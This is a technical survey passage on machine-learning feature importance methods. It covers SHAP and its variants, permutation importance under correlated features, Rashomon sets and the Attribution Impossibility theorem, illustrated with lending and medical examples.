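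Defenders reply that any method with one score per feature has to summarise many coalitions somehow. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) covers a large family of methods that work by removing features, and favours Shapley's formula because it takes every coalition into account and has more of the desirable properties than its rivals. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) accepts that explanations depend on what the user wants to know, and lets the user's beliefs and preferences guide the choice of comparison cases while keeping the axioms. This deals with the unhelpful average, but someone has to state the question first. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) emphasises that there are other ways to assign credit. One is the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally. For the three multiplied features it gives 1/4 each, so the scores add up to only 3/4 of the prediction.

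Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit the way SHAP does. They asked 52 people recruited online to divide a $5 prize among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, where only the best result counted. Shapley's formula gives them $3, $2 and nothing. In this task and in another with 30 people, the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with two rival methods. In a later study by Lundberg and colleagues, 34 people divided the 60-point difference between Model A's average risk and its risk for a patient with fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split between the two symptoms. That result is weak evidence for SHAP in particular, because any method that treats the symptoms alike would give the same split. All three studies tested people's sense of fair division in small examples and did not test whether SHAP values help anyone understand a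 model.

### Sampling and KernelSHAP

Shapley's formula is slow to compute exactly because d features form 2^d coalitions. Twenty features form about a million coalitions, so with 100 background cases, one applicant's SHAP values would require around 100 million runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features.

The simplest shortcut, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed before SHAP existed, is to sample feature orders at random. The program starts with a background case, switches its features to the applicant's values one at a time in a random order, and records how much each switch changes the output. Averaging over many repetitions gives an unbiased estimate, but halving the error takes four times as many orders.

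Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates all the values together with a regression. It adapts LIME, an earlier method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs for altered inputs. KernelSHAP works in four steps:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions.
2. For each one, fill in the unknown features from the background data and average the model's outputs.
3. Give each coalition of s features the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.
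4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the average output from which features are known. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

The weights are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly complete. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has 1/70 of that weight. The empty and complete coalitions have infinite weight, so the regression must match the average prediction and the applicant's prediction exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values when every coalition is included.

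The regression also shows that SHAP values lose information about interactions between features. In the lending example, it starts at 0.25 and adds 0.375 for each known feature, so it predicts 0.625 when only one is known, but the model's actual average in that case is 0.5. Efficiency guarantees that the regression matches the model when all features are known, but its prediction can be wrong when only some are known and features interact.

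Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with sampling feature orders on two decision trees, one using all ten of its features and the other using three of 100. KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations to reach similar accuracy. It is still an approximation, so two runs with different samples of coalitions can give slightly different scores for the same applicant.

### TreeSHAP

For models made of trees, Lundberg and colleagues developed an algorithm that needs no sampling. To run a tree when some features are unknown, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch at each split on a known feature, and at other splits it follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training cases that took it. Suppose the lending tree splits on income first and then, for high incomes, on past default. If we know only that the applicant has no past default, half of the weight goes to the low-income leaf,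 with a score of 0, and half goes to the leaf with a score of 1. The result is 0.5, as in the table above.

Doing this separately for every coalition would take time proportional to T × L × 2^d, where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of leaves in a tree. TreeSHAP reduces this to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree, by sending all the coalitions down each tree together. At each node it tracks the proportion of coalitions of each size that would reach it, because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size. With 100 features and trees of depth 10, this replaces a factor of about 10^30 with a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of that size, with 1,000 trees, in 0.08 seconds. SHAP is practical for forests only because the values for separate trees add up, which relies on the additivity axiom that Kumar and colleagues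 criticise.

TreeSHAP is exact in the sense that it applies Shapley's formula to every coalition, but this does not guarantee that the value function is right. The version described here estimates the average outputs from the training cases in each branch. Another version fills in unknown features from background data, and the two give different results when features are correlated.

### From local values to a global bar chart

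The lending model shows why analysts drop the signs of SHAP values before averaging them into a global ranking.

| Applicant | Score | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of default record |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no default | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| High income, past default | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| Low income, no default | 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| Low income, past default | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

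The plain average of the SHAP values for income is zero, because the positive and negative values cancel. The mean absolute SHAP value is (0.375 + 0.125 + 0.375 + 0.125) / 4 = 0.25. The default record has the same mean, so a bar chart would show two equal bars. Each feature therefore moves the score up or down by 0.25 on average, in the units of the model's output. These averages don't show the direction of the effect, or that income moves the score three times as far for people without a default as for people with one.

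Lundberg and colleagues proposed a summary plot that draws a dot for every case, showing how a feature's effect varies between cases. They used it on a model of survival over 20 years, trained on health data from 9,932 people. Age was the most important risk factor overall. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority of people whose pressure was high, which a bar showing the average would hide.

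Mean absolute SHAP also differs from permutation importance because it measures how far a feature moves the model's outputs, whether or not this makes them more accurate. A column of noise that a forest has memorised can therefore still get a visible bar in a SHAP chart. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant called SAGE, which applies Shapley's formula to the model's average error instead, so features get credit only for improving the predictions.

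## Leaving a feature out when features are correlated

A trained model cannot run with a feature missing, so an analyst who uses permutation importance or SHAP has to substitute other values for it. When features are correlated, the same model can give the same applicant very different scores depending on which values the analyst substitutes.

### Four ways to fill the gap

Suppose a lender's program knows an applicant's age but treats her years in work as unknown. Marginal filling draws the missing value from all the background cases, so a twenty-year-old may get thirty years in work. If S is the set of known features, x holds the applicant's values and f is the model, then

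v(S) = average of f(x for the features in S, background values for the rest)

When several features are unknown, the program takes their values together from one background case. This preserves the correlations among the unknown features but breaks their correlations with the known ones. Permutation importance shuffles one column at a time, which likewise breaks that feature's correlations with the others.

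Conditional filling draws only from cases that match what is known, so a twenty-year-old gets a number of years in work that twenty-year-olds actually have:

v(S) = average of f(X) over cases whose features in S equal the applicant's

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP assumes that the features are independent. As Kumar and colleagues point out, it therefore computes marginal values, so many users have marginal scores even though SHAP's definition is conditional.

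In path-dependent filling, TreeSHAP follows both branches at a split on a left-out feature and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Lundberg and colleagues presented the result as an estimate of the conditional average, but it can differ from both the conditional and the marginal average.

Retraining avoids made-up values by fitting a new model for each set of features S. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines v(S) as the reduction in error that the best model using only S achieves over a constant prediction. A feature's score can then be the reduction it gives alone, the reduction it adds to all the other features, or its Shapley value, which averages the reduction it adds over every order of adding the features. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) describes training one model per subset as accurate but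 requiring a lot of computation. The resulting scores measure what the new models could achieve, not how the lender's existing model reached its output.

### A feature and its exact copy

Suppose a lender stores each applicant's income in two columns, x₁ and x₂, coded as 1 for high and −1 for low. Half of the applicants have high incomes, so both columns average 0. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. For an applicant with a high income, both columns are 1 and the model outputs 1.

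| Known features | Marginal average output | Conditional average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only when x₂ alone is known. Marginal filling then draws x₁ from all applicants, and the outputs average 0. Conditional filling draws x₁ only from applicants whose x₂ is 1. Their x₁ is also 1, so the outputs average 1. Marginal SHAP therefore gives x₁ a value of 1 and x₂ a value of 0. With conditional SHAP, whichever column becomes known first raises the average by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

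Both answers are correct. Overwriting x₂ with a different number would not change the output, so x₂ should score zero if the question is what the model computes with. But someone who could see only x₂ would predict the output perfectly, so x₂ is as informative as x₁ and should have the same score if the question is about information.

Conditional scores also depend on how many copies of a feature the analyst includes. In the earlier lending model, which approves only applicants with a high income and no past default, each of the two features had a SHAP value of 0.375. If a second credit bureau supplies an identical default record, the value of income rises to 0.417 and each default record gets 0.167, according to the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive for redundant features. The model makes the same decisions, but income now looks more important and default history less important,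 even when the values of both copies are added together.

Sometimes one feature determines another but not the reverse, as a postcode determines a region. *RelShap* (2026) analyses this case for a model that adds the effects of two such features. Suppose the applicant's region raises her score by 4 points compared with the average. Marginal SHAP attributes all 4 points to the region. A version that accounts for the one-way dependence moves 2 of them to the postcode, because anyone who knows the postcode also knows the region.

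### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that marginal filling is right in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguished a person's real features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The entered numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations between age and income in the world. To find the effect of one number, we should change it and leave the others with their usual distribution. A conditional average mixes the effect of x₁ into the score for x₂, because observing that x₂ is 1 also tells us something about x₁. They therefore warned researchers against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

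One experiment compared marginal and conditional SHAP on smartphone movement data with 561 features. Each of 1,000 runs trained a linear model to predict one randomly chosen feature from three others, then compared the SHAP values with a benchmark, each feature's weight times its distance from its average. Marginal SHAP came closer to the benchmark than conditional SHAP. This confirms that marginal SHAP recovers what a linear model does with its inputs, even when they are correlated. The experiment cannot show that readers should want this kind of explanation, because the benchmark is itself the marginal SHAP value for a linear model.

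In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional SHAP violates an axiom they call Dummy, which requires that a feature the model never uses get zero. The null player axiom doesn't guarantee this, because x₂ does change the value function. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, conditional SHAP also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor might wrongly conclude from such scores that a model uses a feature the lender deliberately excluded.

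They also found a practical weakness in computing conditional averages the most obvious way, by looking up matching cases in the training data. If each of an applicant's values is unique in the data, as an exact income often is, then matching on any one of them returns only her own record. The first feature to become known therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how near a match must be.

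Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that how to leave a feature out depends on what the scores will be used for. Scores can be "true to the model", showing what this particular model does with its inputs, or "true to the data", showing which features carry information about the outcome. They ran an experiment for each.

One experiment used a logistic regression trained to predict default on loans from a peer-to-peer lending site. Each applicant's features were ranked by SHAP value, and up to ten were then replaced, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used marginal SHAP values. This is almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change produced by setting that feature to its average. The result still matters to applicants, who would waste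 effort changing a feature that the model ignores.

They took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that keeps a few features and drops the rest, often including features nearly interchangeable with those it keeps. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it assigned importance to relevant genes that the lasso had dropped. However, marginal SHAP did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing the conditional SHAP values took six hours.

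Conditional SHAP can also help identify features that stand in for one the model does not have. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model but got a substantial conditional score because it is correlated with features that were. The same calculation could show that a lender's model depends indirectly on ethnicity, but not whether this is harmful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, also find stand-ins.

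The labels *true to the model* and *true to the data* are slightly misleading, since conditional averages use the model too. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) makes this objection and proposes splitting each conditional score into a direct part, through the model's own use of the feature, and an indirect part, through other features. In the copied-column example, the 0.5 for x₂ would be entirely indirect. The paper recommends marginal scores for a court and conditional scores for a hospital.

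Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional SHAP. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland favour conditional SHAP for risk management because marginal SHAP can give correlated features implausibly large scores. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and leaves the marginal one aside. Janzing and colleagues' case for marginal SHAP is stronger when a refused applicant asks what the lender's model did with her details. A doctor who wants to know which measurements carry information about a patient's risk has more reason to choose conditional scores.

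### TreeSHAP and the order of the splits

Path-dependent filling fits neither purpose well, because its scores can depend on how a tree is arranged. Suppose income and past default in the lending model are now correlated. Of 100 training cases, 40 have a high income and no default, 40 have a low income and a default, and the two mixed groups have 10 each. Two trees give every applicant the same output, but one splits on income first and the other on the default record first.

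Suppose an applicant with a high income and no past default scores 1, and only her clean record is known. In the tree that splits on income first, the algorithm gives each income branch half of the weight, because half of the training cases have a high income, and gets an average of 0.5. The correct conditional average is 0.8, because 40 of the 50 people with clean records have high incomes. The algorithm gets this wrong because it weights the income split before it reaches the default split, so the weights include people with past defaults. When only her income is known, the same tree gives 0.8, because the default split is below the income split and its case counts include only people with high incomes.

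| Method | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of default record |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Path-dependent, income split first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, default split first | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The features play identical roles, yet reversing the order of the splits reverses their path-dependent ranking. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that this can happen with trees that compute the same function and have nearly the same impurity, and *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs a pair in which one tree gives a feature a positive score and the other gives it a negative score. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows by example that the algorithm doesn't compute the conditional average its inventors had claimed. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based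 Trees* (2022) traces the error to an implicit assumption that the features used in splits are independent of the others.

Averaging over many differently arranged trees in a forest may reduce the problem but may not eliminate it. TreeSHAP's other version uses background data and produces marginal scores, which depend only on the function the trees compute. Analysts who report TreeSHAP values should therefore say which version they used.

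### Inputs that never occur

The weakness of marginal filling and shuffling is that they create impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. Kumar and colleagues point to features calculated from others, such as the product of two columns. Filling in the product without regard to those columns gives it the wrong value in almost every case.

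Shuffling one of two correlated features can create cases unlike any in the training data, so the model's outputs for them depend on how it extrapolates. Suppose that repayment depends only on age, and that years in work rise closely with age. A forest can then use either feature to separate older borrowers from younger ones. If shuffling gives a sixty-year-old two years in work, trees that split on age still group him with older borrowers, but trees that split on years in work group him with younger ones. The forest's average falls somewhere in between, so his prediction changes, and years in work appears important although it has no effect on repayment. Hooker and Mentch found this pattern in 100 forests, each trained on 200 cases with two features correlated at 0.9 and an outcome that depended on only one of them.

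Their main experiment used ten features with known effects:

outcome = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise

All the features varied between 0 and 1, and only x₁ and x₂ were ever correlated. The researchers generated 50 datasets of 2,000 cases each and trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking was still correct for the linear models. For the forests and neural networks, x₁ and x₂ ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same effect, and often above x₉, which has a larger one.

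Correlation is therefore harmful only when the model is flexible. A linear model extrapolates along the same straight line everywhere, and Hooker and Mentch proved that its permutation importance depends only on each feature's weight and spread. Neural networks fail differently from forests. Their predictions outside the training data vary widely from one trained network to the next, which inflates the importance scores.

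In a further experiment, Hooker and Mentch reduced the effects of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so that both should have ranked fourth from the bottom. They varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. When the correlation was weak, the error vanished in large samples, but when it was strong, the average rank never fell below fifth.

Extrapolation explains only part of the extra importance of x₁ and x₂, as they acknowledge. Two correlated features with similar effects also produce a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often and fit their effects more closely near the edges of the data. Some of the extra importance may therefore reflect how the forest really uses them. A model's owner can also manipulate its importance scores by changing its outputs for impossible inputs, without changing its ordinary predictions.

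### Why correlation can also lower a score

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that correlation reduces permutation importance. They considered p features that all have the same correlation c with one another and the same correlation τ with the outcome. If everything follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the model has learned the true relationship, each feature's importance is

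I = 2 × [τ / (1 − c + pc)]²

For two features with τ = 0.7, this gives each a score of 0.98 when they are independent and 0.27 when their correlation is 0.9. Scores fall further in larger groups. With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, each feature scores 0.44 in a group of two and 0.03 in a group of ten, because shuffling one of the ten leaves nine others that carry much of the same information.

The two results are compatible because the analyses hold different things constant. Hooker and Mentch kept each feature's effect fixed, while Gregorutti and colleagues kept its correlation with the outcome fixed, so each feature's own effect must shrink as the features become more correlated. For a linear model that has learned the true weights, both analyses give a feature the same score, twice its squared weight times its variance. The inflation Hooker and Mentch observed comes from the forests and networks,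 not from this formula.

A negative correlation has the reverse effect. With τ = 0.3, two independent features score 0.18 each, but if their correlation is −0.5, they score 0.72 each. Each feature partly offsets the other's effect on the outcome, so the model needs large weights on both, and shuffling either causes large errors.

The formula implies that discarding the features with the lowest importance scores can remove the most informative ones. In an example from Gregorutti and colleagues, two features each have an association of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while four independent features each have an association of 0.6. The formula gives each correlated feature a score of 0.27 and each independent feature a score of 0.72, so the two most informative features rank last. If the analyst removes one of them, the other's score rises to 0.98 and it ranks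 first. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend recomputing the scores after every removal instead of discarding features in the order of the original ranking.

### The Bank of England staff experiment

*Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes a larger test. It used two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows, 50 features, and an outcome that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset, while in the other most were weakly correlated (median absolute correlation about 0.20) and a few more strongly, as is common in economic and credit data.

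They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and applied four methods to each: SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. They then measured how well each method's ranking of the top ten features matched the ranking by true weights, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They repeated this 500 times.

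With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. One or more of the three most influential features often dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no influence moved up. An analyst with a single real dataset could not tell whether agreement was high or low in her case.

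Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods make it hard to see what drives a model's behaviour. Their experiment does not quite test this, because they compared the scores with the weights that generated the data, not with what the fitted models had learned. When x₁ and x₂ are correlated, a forest can easily rely on x₂ even if the data were generated from x₁. A perfect explanation of that forest would rank x₂ highly, but by their measure, that ranking would be an error.

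Scores can thus disagree with the true relationships because the model learned different ones, because the scores misdescribe the model, or both. In a linear regression, we can separate these causes by comparing the scores with the fitted weights. If the scores matched the fitted weights but not the true ones, the disagreement would come from the regression. The results of Janzing and colleagues and of Hooker and Mentch suggest that marginal SHAP and permutation importance would match the fitted weights. The two causes are harder to separate in forests and neural networks, because extrapolation can distort the scores too.

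A very accurate model may still have learned the wrong relationships. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast a simple chaotic system whose equations are known. The network explained 99.99% of the variation in new data. Yet the situations where its forecasts were best could be the ones where the importance scores of its inputs differed most from those calculated from the equations.

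The Bank staff's warning therefore holds for readers who want to learn what drives defaults in the world, no matter where the error arises. It is much weaker evidence that SHAP wrongly explains why a particular model refused an applicant.

### Conditional scores, grouping and retraining

One remedy is to keep the trained model but stop giving it impossible inputs. For permutation importance, an analyst can shuffle a feature only among cases that are similar in the other features, for example by swapping years in work only between people of about the same age. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a version of this conditional permutation and an alternative that uses knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones but add no information about the outcome. They report that these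 methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation. Gregorutti and colleagues considered an earlier form of conditional permutation too slow for problems with several hundred features.

Another remedy is to retrain the model without the feature. Hooker and Mentch also tried a variant that shuffles the feature before retraining, to keep the number of inputs the same. They compared this variant with ordinary out-of-bag permutation importance for a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by the ordinary score but low after retraining, probably because other features, such as the feels-like temperature, contain nearly the same information.

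The example of the copied column shows what these remedies measure. Suppose the outcome equals x₁, as the model's output does. The table gives the increase in average squared error when we leave out one column or both.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional shuffling | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dropping and retraining | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Conditional shuffling gives x₁ a score of zero, even though the model uses only x₁, because x₂ determines the value of x₁. Retraining without x₁ also gives zero because the new model uses x₂ instead. Both methods measure what a feature adds to the others, so an analyst who deleted every feature with a score of zero would lose all the information about income. The last column avoids this error, and Hooker and Mentch stress that its result can't be worked out from the single scores. They say the most reliable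 check they know is to examine pairs of features together, with retraining.

Grouping extends this idea to SHAP. If the two copies of income count as one feature, marginal and conditional SHAP no longer disagree, and both give the group a value of 1. Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting scores for groups such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, which may also be easier to read. But a group's score cannot show which of its members the model uses, and features in different groups may still be correlated. In data like theirs, with many weak correlations spread over fifty features, there may be no clear way to divide the features, and they admit that defining groups can become a separate research task.

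Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs without grouping features, but it needs a good estimate of how every set of features depends on every other. With 50 features, there are about 10¹⁵ sets. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds that accurate estimates are difficult except for linear models, but says an imperfect conditional score may still be better than a marginal one for some purposes. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also considers the need to model these dependencies the main disadvantage compared with marginal SHAP. Errors in the estimated dependencies can change the scores even when the lender's model is known exactly.

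Newer methods address the estimation problem directly. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops an estimator for continuous features that models their dependence separately from each feature's distribution. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses networks pre-trained on many tables, which can predict from a new set of columns without retraining. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that multiplies each output by the likelihood of its input, so impossible applicants have no effect on the scores. The scores then add up to a mixture of output and likelihood, which is harder to explain to an applicant than a number of points.

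When features are strongly correlated, retraining can supplement SHAP. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, describe a procedure that repeatedly removes the top feature, retrains the model, and uses the resulting changes to reorder the original list. On airline satisfaction data from 500 passengers, it moved ease of online booking from fifteenth place to fifth. The move shows that the feature's original position depended on the other features in the model, but the correct ranking is unknown, so we can't tell whether fifth place is right.

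## Importance to one model, to other models and in the world

Even a perfectly computed importance score shows only how much one trained model relies on a feature. The answer can be completely different if a reader wants to know whether every equally accurate model would rely on that feature, or whether the feature influences the outcome in the world.

Suppose that half of a lender's past borrowers moved house shortly before applying. Of those who moved, 80% defaulted, compared with 20% of the others. As in the earlier example, unrecorded job losses caused both the moves and the defaults. The lender recorded the moves in two columns that always match, one from the application form and one from the electoral register. Model A predicts a default whenever the form shows a recent move, and Model B whenever the register does. Both models make the same predictions and are wrong for 20% of borrowers.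 Shuffling the column that a model uses raises its error to 50%, which is no better than chance.

| | Form column | Register column |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in Model A's error after shuffling | 30 points | 0 |
| Rise in Model B's error after shuffling | 0 | 30 points |
| Fall in defaults if nobody had moved | 0 | 0 |

Model A relies entirely on the form column, but another model can be equally accurate without it. If the lender has no other useful data, every model this accurate must use at least one of the two columns. Preventing the moves would not have prevented any defaults, because the borrowers would still have lost their jobs.

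### The Rashomon effect and model class reliance

Breiman named this kind of disagreement between good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. According to *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025), the classical importance scores do not reflect this effect because they describe only the model being explained.

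Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed measuring a feature's importance across all good models. They start with a version of permutation importance that divides the two errors instead of subtracting them:

model reliance = error after shuffling / error before shuffling

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. Model A's reliance is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for the form column and 1 for the register column.

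The analyst then chooses a reference model, a tolerance, and a class of models, such as all linear models. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error exceeds the reference model's by no more than the tolerance. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance within this set. Among the lender's most accurate rules, the range for the form column is 1 to 2.5. If we shuffle both columns together, all of these rules have a reliance of exactly 2.5, so they rely equally on the information in the two columns even though they differ in how much they rely on each one.

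Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Using the records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they considered flexible models that predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. They kept those with an error at most about 10% above the reference model's. Shuffling race and sex together multiplied the error of these models by between 1.00 and 1.56. For age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, the range was 1.77 to 3.61. All the accurate models therefore relied more on these three variables than on race and sex, although the ranges overlap slightly once we allow for sampling error.

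This conclusion applies to COMPAS itself only if the class contains an accurate model that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, and outsiders cannot check whether it does. Prior offences can also stand in for race where police arrest some groups more often, so low reliance on the race column would not show that race is irrelevant to the score.

The range can also miss the reliance of the process that generates the data. Fisher and colleagues tested this by fitting linear models to simulated data with increasingly curved relationships. With moderate curvature, their intervals still contained the true reliance as often as they should, while ordinary intervals based on a single model began to miss it too often. With strong curvature, both kinds missed it too often, and larger samples generally made this worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

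Even among small models, the best one can rank features very differently from other nearly optimal models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature ranking from the best shallow tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 nearly optimal ones. Agreement, on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order), was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, 0.02 on the anneal dataset and −0.22 on a dataset about bank customers. Using the best 100 trees instead of only the best one raised agreement to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64, so an analyst may not need thousands of models.

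Importance scores that summarize many models also have weaknesses. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that scores computed over a Rashomon set can change when the data change slightly, and combines results from many resampled datasets to get a stable distribution. But *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) points out that a set of trees may contain many that compute the same function with their splits arranged differently. Counting each of these trees gives too much weight to the features they use. Correcting for this brought the scores closer to the known answer in a simulation.

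### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can satisfy three requirements at once when good models disagree:

- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher importance score.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties.

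The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another model scores the second higher. The paper calls this the Rashomon property.

The proof needs only the lender's two columns. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say the form. If the ranking is also stable, it must put the form first for Model B too. But Model B gives the register a higher score, so to be faithful the ranking must put the register first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts the register first instead, the same contradiction arises with Model A, which gives the form a higher score.

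The proof follows almost directly from the Rashomon property. It applies to any importance score, and correlation matters only as a reason to expect the property to hold. Caraker and colleagues prove that the property holds when two features play interchangeable roles in the data, because swapping the features' roles in a model then produces an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged. Real features are rarely interchangeable, and a training program may never produce the swapped model. For example, when Caraker and colleagues turned off random sampling of cases and features in XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, it gave identical rankings in all 50 runs.

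The theorem also requires the ranking to be faithful to every model at once. A lender that runs one fixed model can have a faithful and complete ranking for it, and two auditors who examine that model can agree on the ranking. Problems arise when the lender retrains the model, or when someone treats the ranking as a fact about the data.

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unequal the scores of correlated features become, and these results need much stronger assumptions. For gradient boosting, they assume that a feature's score is proportional to the number of splits on it, and that the first feature chosen from a correlated group takes a particular share of the splits. If ρ is the correlation within the group, then

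score of the first feature / score of another feature = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.3, but in their simulations the ratio of splits was only 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees of depth three and 1.9 for depth six. They fitted a correction for trees with a single split and describe their quantitative results as order-of-magnitude predictions. They used the proof checker Lean to verify that the formula follows from its assumptions, which doesn't show that the assumptions describe real software.

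For random forests, they argue informally that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, because each tree trains separately and no feature gets a lasting advantage from being chosen first. They did not test the implication that large forests should divide importance more evenly between correlated features than boosted trees do.

### How often the order changes

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They ranked the features in each model by mean absolute SHAP value and compared the order of feature pairs with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features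 and 93% among those with 20 or more.

A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, however unimportant the two features are. The paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the "most important feature", which the survey did not measure. Caraker and colleagues regard 68% as a lower bound, because 20 models give only a 32% chance of detecting a pair whose true rate is exactly 10%. But chance can also push stable pairs over the threshold. By their figures, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing it. A dataset with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. This may partly explain why datasets with many features did so badly.

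In their breast cancer case study, two measurements of cell nuclei, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order of importance reversed 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 reversed only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important. In the case study of 32,581 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age contributed about three times as much.

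Some of the instability in the breast cancer data came from how the researchers measured it. When each model had its own test cases, 162 of the 435 pairs were unstable, but the number fell to 102 when all the models used the same test cases. Random variation in SHAP's calculations matters less, since rerunning SHAP on one fixed neural network changed far fewer rankings than retraining the network did.

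The instability could affect what lenders tell applicants. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models on them. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given would have depended on which model the lender used. The simulation made instability more likely because a model can easily substitute salary, bonuses and similar kinds of income for one another.

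### Averaging over many models

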